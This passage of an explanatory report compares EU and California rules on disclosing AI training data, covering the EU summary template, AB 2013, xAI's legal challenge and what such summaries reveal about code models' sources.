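The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of the summary, which has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model, and gives the amount of each type of data as one of three very broad ranges. The second lists the data sources. The third describes how the provider respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished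 model looks up while answering.

The required detail depends on the source, as the European Commission explains:

- Providers must name large public datasets.
- For private datasets from third parties, a general description is enough unless the dataset is already publicly known.
- For data they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10% of internet domains, measured by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5%, or 1,000 domains.
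- For data that another model generated, they must name that model if it is a general-purpose model on the market.

They do not have to list individual works or give the proportions in which they mixed their sources. The Commission limited the detail partly to protect trade secrets.

A company that modifies a model heavily enough to count as its provider reports only the training data it added and names the model it started from. If Cursor's Composer 2 fell under this rule, its summary would describe Cursor's own training data and name Kimi K2.5. For information about the data used to train Kimi K2.5, a reader would depend on whatever its maker had published.

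The Commission could not enforce the duty for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines for a missing or inadequate summary can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

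The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office will check whether a provider has filled in the template properly, but not whether a particular work was in the training data.

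### California's law and the case against it

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to disclose information about their training data. It applies to systems made available to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics developers must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, when it was collected, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must also disclose whether and why they cleaned the data, but not whether they checked it for malicious code.

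The law has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models. A three-person team that fine-tunes an open model and releases it publicly may have to publish a summary if the fine-tuning materially changes what the model does or how well it does it.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose AI models | Generative AI systems open to the public |
| In force since | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 |
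| Amount of data | Three broad ranges | Number of data points; estimates allowed for changing datasets |
| List of individual works | Not required | Not required |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None in the law itself |

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so its enforcement depends on other laws. California would probably use its Unfair Competition Law against a developer that published none of the required documentation.

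xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that publishing trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. Even a partial account of its sources, it says, could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only facts that help customers choose a product, which its attorney general called "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts allow governments more room to regulate commercial speech than other kinds.

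On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still comply. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine other disclosure laws.

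xAI's worry about rivals has a counterpart in security, since a builder that names its sources also tells attackers where to plant files. For public code this adds little risk, because anyone can guess that builders collect code from GitHub. It is a stronger reason for discretion about a small, specialised source that an outsider could easily influence.

### What can a programmer learn from a summary?

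Suppose the student wants to know whether a model learned from the customer-lookup script. If the builder used The Stack v3, a European summary should name the dataset, and the student can search its records for the repository. If the builder crawled GitHub directly, the template only requires it to list the domain, so the single entry "github.com" can cover millions of repositories. The Commission encourages providers to answer rightsholders' questions about domains missing from the list, but that would not help the student, because github.com is already on it. A security team tracing a malicious repository would have the same difficulty.

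*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five European summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many of those companies had released updated models since the summary template appeared. Fines were not yet possible at that point, and some of these companies may have published summaries since. The paper also introduces a scoring system with 242 measures for judging whether a summary is clear, complete and useful to someone who wants to exercise their rights. Regulators can use it to tell a serious summary from a token one.

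Large companies have published summaries under California's law, but they are very general. OpenAI's disclosure covers data across its systems, including those that write code. According to Popular AI, it groups the data into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. Those categories do not show which repositories OpenAI used, under which licences, or what it did about insecure code.

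The most informative disclosures about code models, such as BigCode's file records for StarCoder2 and NVIDIA's account of its midtraining mixture, go well beyond what either law requires, so a builder with something to hide can comply while disclosing far less.
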